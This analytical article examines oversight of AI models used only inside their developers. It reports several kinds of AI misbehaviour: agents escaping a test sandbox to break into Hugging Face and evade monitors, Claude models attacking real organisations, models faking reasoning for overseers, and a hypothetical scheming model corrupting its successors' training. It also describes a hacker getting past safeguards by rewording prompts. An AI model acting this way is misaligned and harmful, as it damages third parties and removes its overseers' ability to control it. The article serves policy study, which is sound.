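# Oversight of AI models that are used only inside the company that built them

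## How a company can keep its best model and sell what it produces

Internal deployment, called "internal use" in statutes, is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it. This work ranges from drafting memos to designing experiments, but most concern is about models that help build other models by writing code, running tests or producing training text. A developer can keep such a model entirely in-house and still earn money from it by selling weaker models made with its help. Because most AI rules, outside tests and public benchmarks apply once a model is released, the stronger model can stay largely hidden from outsiders.

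Meta came close to this arrangement in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced three language models. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), Maverick had 400 billion and Scout had 109 billion. Anyone could download Maverick and Scout. Meta kept Behemoth, which was still in training, but had already used it to help train the two smaller models and credited their quality to this. Meta also reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, a claim outsiders could not check.

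The technique is distillation, which trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and those probabilities hold more information than the single word that actually follows in a text. If the teacher rates "sofa" and "couch" almost equally likely, the student learns that the two are nearly interchangeable, which it could not learn from a page containing only "sofa". Training adjusts the student until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. Meta blended the teacher's probabilities with the actual words of the training text, in proportions that shifted as training went on. A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on those. With either method, the student costs less to run and can keep much of the teacher's skill. DistilBERT, a 2019 student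 of Google's language model BERT, had little more than half the parameters, ran about 60% faster and kept roughly 97% of BERT's performance, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. Leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Meta never released Behemoth. It first postponed the release to June 2025 and then to "fall or later" as its engineers struggled to improve the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). By July, Meta had finished training the model but was holding it back because of disappointing internal results, and testing had reportedly stopped, according to a New York Times account carried in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation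 on openness*. The online notes *Llama 4* also attribute the end of the project to poor performance. Behemoth is therefore an imperfect example, because Meta gave the small models away instead of selling them, the model it kept may not have been much good, and that model's only known use was to teach other models.

OpenAI is a better example of staff using a strong model internally. Its GPT-6 Astra became available in September 2026, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the company running experiments on Astra in July and August. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that the jump in productivity had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (post quoted in Liberty, *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). By mid-August, AI agents (programs that carry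 out long tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. That figure covers coding agents running on any model, and OpenAI cautions that such numbers probably overstate how much research as a whole is speeding up.

The full arrangement combines Meta's teacher with OpenAI's in-house researcher, and some people at the leading companies now want to adopt it deliberately. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Customers would get products built for particular fields, such as science or enterprise work.

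### Release, restricted release and derivatives

Release means making a model available outside the developer, to the public or to selected customers. In a restricted release, only chosen partners get the model, under conditions the developer sets. A derivative is a released model built from a stronger one by distillation, by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for some purpose) or by using data the stronger model generated. Maverick and Scout are derivatives of Behemoth.

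A weaker product can be the strong model itself with added safeguards, rather than a derivative of it. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to everyone and offers Claude Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the pair first appeared in June, these safeguards handed some questions to an older, less capable model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Outside the blocked topics, then, Fable customers use the strong model itself and can find out what it does, whereas Maverick users never use Behemoth.

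### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers do not agree on what "internal deployment" should cover. The common definition is making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and it comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but also requires the system to be operating and doing tasks, so a tool that engineers have built but not yet put to work counts as still in development.

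The problem with this definition is the word "exclusively". Astra met the definition in August 2026 and stopped meeting it in September, although the release did not require OpenAI's researchers to change how they used the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise roughly this objection in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They argue that, for most concerns, it makes no difference whether customers also have the model. Outsiders need to know how much the company lets the model do unsupervised and what would stop it if it went wrong.

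They therefore define internal deployment by the work. A model counts if it does "privileged tasks" in the lab, released or not, and their list of such tasks runs as follows:

- AI research and development
- machine learning engineering
- generating training data
- evaluating models
- alignment and safety research
- maintaining the core infrastructure for building and running models

A definition based on availability can easily miss that the copy of a model staff use may be far less constrained than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit experimental code or launch training runs.

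The newer definition also has gaps, because every task it lists is part of making AI. A company could use an unreleased model and its users' personal data to tune its product to keep them scrolling, and that would not count as a privileged task. A finished model sitting unused on a server does no privileged tasks either, though someone could still steal it. Charnock and colleagues want a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. They expect that any such model in use will very likely do privileged tasks anyway. That seems reasonable for companies whose main business is building AI, but less so for a company that mostly runs a social network.

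"Internal deployment" here means a developer's own use of a model, whether or not customers also have it. An "internal-only model" is one that the developer uses itself and offers to nobody else.

### Late, to partners only, or never

Talk of "secret" models often runs together three situations that call for different worries.

Some companies use a model internally for months before releasing it. The time between first internal use and release is the release lag. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it was about six months, according to Stix and colleagues. A late release still brings all the scrutiny that follows any release, but too late for whatever the model did in the meantime, which for Astra included moving part of a product plan forward by half a year.

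Other models go to selected partners. Claude Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview. With this kind of release, outsiders can at least see when the model fails, though the terms of access may limit what they can publish. A restricted release can also precede a general one. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September for selected organisations, with wider access planned over the following days.

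Some models are never released. Behemoth is one, and Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, is another, according to The Decoder. Safe Superintelligence says that it will have a single product, a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues infer that everything it builds along the way will very likely stay inside the company.

Outsiders cannot tell whether an unreleased model is late or will never be released. Behemoth seemed only to be late for months, and Nusca notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The motive is just as hard to determine. A company may keep a model because it disappointed, because it costs too much to serve to millions of people, or because nobody has found a way to make it safe. Stix and colleagues stress two competitive reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more used internally than sold, and keeping it internal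 prevents rivals from using it. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about a model's strength from the fact that a company is holding it back.

### How outsiders learn what a model can do

Releasing a model works as a form of oversight, although nobody designed it to. Kwon and Casper list the signals it produces: market entry, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Documents that developers publish or file at release also belong on the list. The table shows what happens to each of these when a model stays inside the company.

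| Source | What outsiders normally get from it | If the developer does not release the model |
|---|---|---|
| The product itself | The model's existence, price, speed and advertised abilities | Disappears |
| Users | Reports of failures, surprises and misuse, from a great many people | Disappears |
| Independent benchmarks and researchers | Scores that others can repeat and compare | Disappears, unless the developer invites a tester |
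| Competitors | Rival tests of the developer's claims, and attempts to copy the model | Disappears |
| Press | Hands-on reviews and investigations | Survives in part, through leaks and interviews |
| Documents at release | Published test results and safety reports; filings with regulators | Mostly disappears, though some laws ask for reports on internal use |

Competitors may be the quickest to examine a newly released model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax to copy Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Chinese developers could not query Astra in August, but they gave it the same attention after its release, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*.

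Kwon and Casper go further, claiming that internal deployment generates no such signals and that information gets out only when a company chooses to disclose it. This claim is too strong for 2026. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and no company would have chosen to reveal its models that way. Mills cites both as evidence that the public can already see how powerful these models are, and her own article relies on accounts from employees.

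Still, these are poor substitutes for a release. A famous proof shows the best a model has done on a problem the company picked, and a break-in shows a single incident. Neither shows how often the model succeeds or fails on ordinary work. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, days after announcing Astra. Its announcement of the solution, which Liberty quotes, credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", run as roughly 10,000 agents at once. This shows that a stronger model exists, but almost nothing about how much stronger it is at anything else.

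When a company sells derivatives of its best model, outsiders still have one more source of information about that model, because anyone can test the derivatives. How much a student model's scores reveal about its teacher is an important technical question.

### Where the views part

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether it matters, largely because they expect harm to come from different places. Someone who mainly fears misuse by strangers will think a model is safer when strangers cannot reach it, and will see release as the natural point for rules to apply. But a model could also sabotage the research it is helping with, break out of a test, or be stolen before any customer has it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which leaves open whether it is safer than releasing the model.

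If a company's internal model were a few weeks ahead of its released models, regulators would be only slightly behind. But if it were a year ahead, and the company used that time to build the next model, regulators might be studying the wrong generation of models. It is unclear which is closer to the truth, or whether anyone outside the company could tell.

Developers can write reports about their internal models. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, but concede that outsiders without access to the models would struggle to check them. It is unclear whether such reports are enough or whether somebody independent has to test the models. Disclosure might also speed up competition, if news that one company had shifted its computing power to internal research pushed its rivals to do the same.

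## The case that oversight must begin before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in January 2025, argues that testing just before release does not suit powerful AI, because a model can harm the public before it has any customers. Testing just before sale makes sense when the main danger is to a product's buyers, which is why carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials. By the start of 2025, many AI developers' safety policies followed the same pattern.

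Thieves could steal a model before its release. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A safety test at release would not prevent this. METR adds that a company can end the risks of using a model by telling people to stop using it, but this does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. On this view, training a model is harder to reverse than selling access to it.

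Employees could also misuse the model. METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. And the model itself could act on goals nobody meant to give it. METR's examples include an AI agent that sabotages research, copies its own weights to outside computers, or persuades or coerces people into helping it. Some of this could happen while the model is still in training.

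METR regards tests before release as probably necessary and accepts that they can prevent a good deal of harm by customers, such as cybercrime. But it compares advanced AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose handlers must have strong security long before deployment. Stix and colleagues found several such precedents in American law. For example, a company that wants to test a new chemical on a small market must first satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. The permit then limits how much the company can make and how many people it can expose.

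METR also objects to the secrecy. A developer that announces a model only on release has exposed people to its risks without their knowledge or consent, and has left them no time to prepare. People who know that an image generator can produce convincing fake photographs can be more sceptical of photographs, which makes them harder to fool. METR concedes that secrecy has the benefit of making a model a little harder to target.

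### A model that helps to build its successors

Stix and colleagues develop the worry about unintended goals into a detailed scenario. It begins with misalignment, meaning that a model's goals differ from what its developers intended. This can happen because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. A misaligned model might also scheme, meaning that it pursues its goals covertly while appearing to cooperate. Even a model with a harmless-looking goal could come to seek more computing power and try to avoid being switched off, because both make almost any ambitious goal easier to reach.

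In the scenario, a company gives a highly capable model the broad mission of improving AI research. Early on, the model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it larger projects and more freedom. It then runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions and staff who want to change its objective. Quietly working around these obstacles gets results, so the process that rewards results also rewards the workarounds. After enough repetitions, gaining resources and avoiding oversight become stable habits, and in the extreme case they replace the original mission.

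By this stage the model is writing much of the code that trains the next model. It could alter the training process, weaken the monitoring or sabotage the safety research most likely to expose it, and this would affect its successors. By the time the developers noticed, copies could be running throughout the company, and regaining control might be extremely difficult.

A simple calculation shows why Stix and colleagues expect little time to notice. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Efficiency after t years is then 3^t times what it was at the start. If AI researchers raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9, efficiency grows as 9^t, which reaches 3 when t is one half, so a year's progress takes six months. This doubles the speed of progress, although Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. Tripling the speed would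 require a yearly factor of 27 and would fit a year's progress into four months. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. More importantly, a company has a strong incentive to put each better model to work immediately, so faster progress leaves less time to examine one model before it starts building the next.

The scenario requires a lot to go wrong in sequence. When Stix and colleagues wrote it in April 2025, researchers had seen only clumsy scheming in controlled experiments, and nobody could fully automate AI research. Full automation has since become less hypothetical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Crossing that threshold would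 not show whether any of them would scheme.

### A company that nobody can check

In the other scenario, which does not require a misaligned model, a company uses its internal model to make very rapid gains through better software alone. Outsiders have often been able to infer big advances from chip purchases and data centre construction, but software gains leave no such trace. Stix and colleagues therefore think that such a surge might produce no "externally visible warning shots".

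The company could then outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry, faster than regulators could respond and with few human workers in a position to object. Governments might gradually come to depend on the company for intelligence analysis or military planning. In a worse scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model and use it to seize power. Coups normally need many conspirators, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plot, but a small group with a model that was very good at hacking and persuasion might need hardly anyone else.

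This is the most speculative part of the case. It depends on a level of secrecy that the leading companies have not achieved, as the leaks to Mills show, but a government cannot use leaks to measure how powerful a model is.

Kwon and Casper make a more modest version of the argument that does not depend on coups or runaway progress. Companies use their internal models to design future products, so decisions that outsiders don't see determine what the public eventually gets, and when. Even someone who cares only about released models therefore has a reason to care about unreleased ones.

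### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its code of practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that the American texts name dangers such as loss of human control, but that many of the rules for addressing those dangers are written for a product that a company finishes, tests and then sells. Such dangers are especially likely to arise inside a developer, where models have more permissions and fewer safeguards.

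California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word. If ten engineers try out a new model in March and every team relies on it to write code by June, the company could date the start of extensive use to almost any week in between, or argue that it was still doing research.

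A single assessment of an internal AI system can quickly go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, engineers fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March it may have substantially different abilities, but the company has nothing new to disclose if it judged each change too small to matter. Released products change too, but customers want stable versions, which gives regulators something fixed to examine. Quarterly reports help only somewhat, because the system has probably changed by the time a regulator reads about it. The EU's code of practice does better by tying reassessment to changes in capability, although the developer still judges which changes are material.

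Regulators may not know that an internal model exists. Normally a regulator establishes that a law covers a company, demands documents and then checks whether the company complied. With an internal model, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. To show that the law applies, it needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and whether anyone is using it, but it cannot legally demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

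The federal bill has this circular problem. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials would have to know which developers to ask and what to ask for. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the developer released the model outside the company. A developer could therefore ignore the bill for years while running a powerful internal model, and officials might never find out unless an employee told them. New York partly solves the problem by requiring large developers to register, but its register will list companies, not their models.

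This circularity is probably less of a problem in practice than in theory. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and officials know which ones they are, so they could ask each for a list of its largest models. Checking that the list was complete would be much harder. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

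### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an unreleased model did serious damage outside the company that built it. OpenAI was using a set of problems named ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced public model, and a research model used only inside the company. From 8 July, AI agents running on these models escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems to look for them.

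According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and other credentials, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to places the public could see. METR, which investigated the incident with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

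Besides breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal's own platform was unharmed. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal-only model, from the same family as Astra, used material left by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

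OpenAI concluded that the internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role". The model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it. It carried out the main chain of attacks, while Sol's agents had smaller roles, such as reproducing one of the attacks and copying some protected data. OpenAI first described the model as a "pre-release model" but explained a week later that it had never meant to release it, so a rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it.

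The order in which the companies learned of the attack also supports earlier oversight. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. During training runs in May, agents left one another unauthorised messages and reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the hacking test, but they decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI published these details on 26 August. If the agents had never accessed another company's systems, outsiders might still not know what happened in May and June.

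No American law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that state laws do not cover it, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it shows the need for stronger duties to share information. The EU does require reports of serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the possibility that EU rules do not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

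### Four intrusions at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. They found a fourth in August. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

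| Model | What it did to outsiders | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it could not abort its task | Anthropic released a later version |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Released |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter its database | Restricted release |
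| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped | Internal |

Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in the first three cases and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. Hugging Face had detected its intruders, but these two failures show that regulators cannot count on victims to do so.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to a failure of setup than of the models. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had looked better because it stopped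 by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

Tests at release can miss serious misalignment. Anthropic's audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Moving the tests outside the company does not remove the danger either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

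### What incidents in testing can prove

All of these intrusions happened during tests in which the models were asked to hack, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do harm while helping staff with ordinary work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and says the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three intrusions it studied in depth. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face.

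Both companies had switched those safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI also had early trouble outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried to break through to the internet to get them. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily paused access to another model, already in internal use, after the model got around internal controls and, in a separate case, disguised its actions to evade a monitor. These episodes were less severe than the Hugging Face attack but much closer to routine internal use.

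The incidents only partly support the scenario in which a model corrupts its successors. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment became more common during one training run and that training then reinforced them, which is close to what Stix and colleagues imagined. OpenAI was also already building other models from the one that led the attack, and had to halt work on those too. But the agents were trying to get answers to a test, and Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. None of the incidents involved theft of a model's weights or misuse by an employee, so they don't test METR's other two warnings.

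Commentators disagree about how much these incidents show. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like the one at Hugging Face and that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent one. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Anthropic's four cases partly support her view, since a properly closed connection would have prevented them all. The Hugging Face case fits it less well, because the connection was supposed to be closed and the agents found a way out.

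Release did not expose these intrusions, although a defender of regulation at release could say that the law would eventually have covered several of the models involved, which were on sale or soon would be. Mythos 5 went to its first outside users in June, and nobody discovered what it had done until Anthropic searched its records in late July. Users and rival companies can find out how a model behaves for them, but they cannot see what it did in an earlier test.

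The incidents also complicate METR's advice that developers test for dangerous abilities earlier and improve internal security and monitoring. Earlier testing alone would not have prevented any of these intrusions, because they happened during tests for dangerous abilities. The stronger lesson is that tests need better containment, and that someone with the authority to stop them should have seen the warning signs in May instead of July.

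## The case for keeping the strongest model inside and regulating at release

None of those incidents shows that the public would have been safer if the models had been on sale. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had sold access to it, any customer could have tried to use it to attack a target of their own. The basic argument for keeping a dangerous model inside the company is that outsiders cannot misuse it there, and defenders have time to fix the systems it would attack before outsiders get access.

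A separate argument is that legal duties should begin only when a company releases a model, because earlier duties would hamper research and force companies to reveal information better kept secret. People can accept the case for keeping a model inside the company and still reject this one. Anthropic kept a model from the public on safety grounds, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws that apply inside the company. His proposals, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include outside evaluators with employee-like access and a limit on how fast AI can build better AI.

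### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that only selected partners could use. Without human guidance, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic explained in the system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model, that these skills would help attackers as well as defenders if everyone had them. It added in a footnote that its own policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to hold the model back. American law did not require this either. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that California makes large developers review their risk assessments before deploying a model but does not forbid them to release a dangerous one.

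Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The company's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to use the model to find and fix security flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work.

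Some independent writers supported Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had acted out of general caution about a model that proved harmless, whereas Mythos Preview would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. He also pointed out that Anthropic could, in theory, have used those attacks itself, which restricting outside access does not prevent.

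The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity skills blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and gave Mythos 5 to vetted users. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, apparently because it feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone to comply, and it restored them after the Commerce Department lifted the order, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

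### What the head start achieved

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to a progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. There the results thinned out quickly between discovery and repair:

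| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some nobody had checked | 530 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 75 |

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. A serious one took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Withholding a model therefore helps defenders only if they have enough people to use the extra time. Once a flaw is public, defenders also have to patch it before attackers exploit it. In tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

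The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found it suspicious that the data showed so few repairs. The low number is explained by the 90 days software makers customarily get to fix a flaw, most of which still remained. Later evidence gives more support to his other complaint, that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck tried to match Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes against its published records and could not. One list had 70 entries from the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and another had 82. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping, partly by AI, but still considered such tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

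Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a slightly different ability, whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network that had no defenders. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. It was probably the best attacker of its time, but its lead gave defenders little reassurance because a rival had reached a similar level at almost the same time.

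OpenAI also allowed only vetted users unrestricted use of its cyber models. Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, as of June 2026, the best of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. That lag, counted from April, implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in six to twelve months. On either estimate, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders months of extra time.

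Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should work on securing their systems instead. He describes a careless hacker who used two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models' safeguards flagged ten violations across more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, the hacker softened his wording, insisted that he had permission and carried on.

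His example also supports keeping the strongest model inside. The hacker could do this because both models were on the market and their safeguards hardly slowed him down. If safeguards on a released model are this weak, withholding a much stronger one may be the only protection that works, even if only for half a year.

### Who counts as a defender

A few months' warning greatly helps the companies that get it. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, suggests the delay could give defenders useful time but objects that the first companies to get access were "already large enough to be in the room". The large American banks had access but European banks did not, and European authorities spent weeks asking for it. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, says in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer,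 2026) that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to this power.

The choice has a reasonable defence. A flaw in Windows or the Linux kernel exposes everyone who runs it, so giving the model to the people who maintain such software protects far more people than the partners themselves. In June Anthropic began admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. But it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, and after the expansion about 200 had them, which left others, such as a regional hospital with its own old software, still without access.

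It is also odd for one company to draw up the list. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, told Schaefer that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The point is fair, though it also served OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company was offering its own cyber model to European authorities at the time. Anthropic was also not entirely free to choose, because Washington had opposed wider access to Mythos even before it forced the June shutdown.

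### When staff cannot control the model

By November the argument for withholding models had changed. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning, or wrote out false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

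Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted to keep frontier models inside the company and sell only narrower products, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Most of these accounts are anonymous, but they fit what both companies have admitted about the summer's break-ins.

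In April, Anthropic had worried about what outsiders would do with Mythos Preview, and withholding a model reduces that risk reasonably well. It does not protect against a model that deceives its supervisors, because internal use leaves the model with those same people, who may give it more freedom than any customer could. Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to accept this, telling Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models. Of the options the employees discussed, only stopping training would remove this danger, and only for models that do not exist yet.

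The podcaster Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that if a company cannot trust a model with customers, it should not let that model build the next one. He compares keeping such a model internal to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. He says that making a model safe for the public is only part of what a company must do before trusting it to build a successor. In his view, monitors that cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon will not catch it corrupting its successor's training data.

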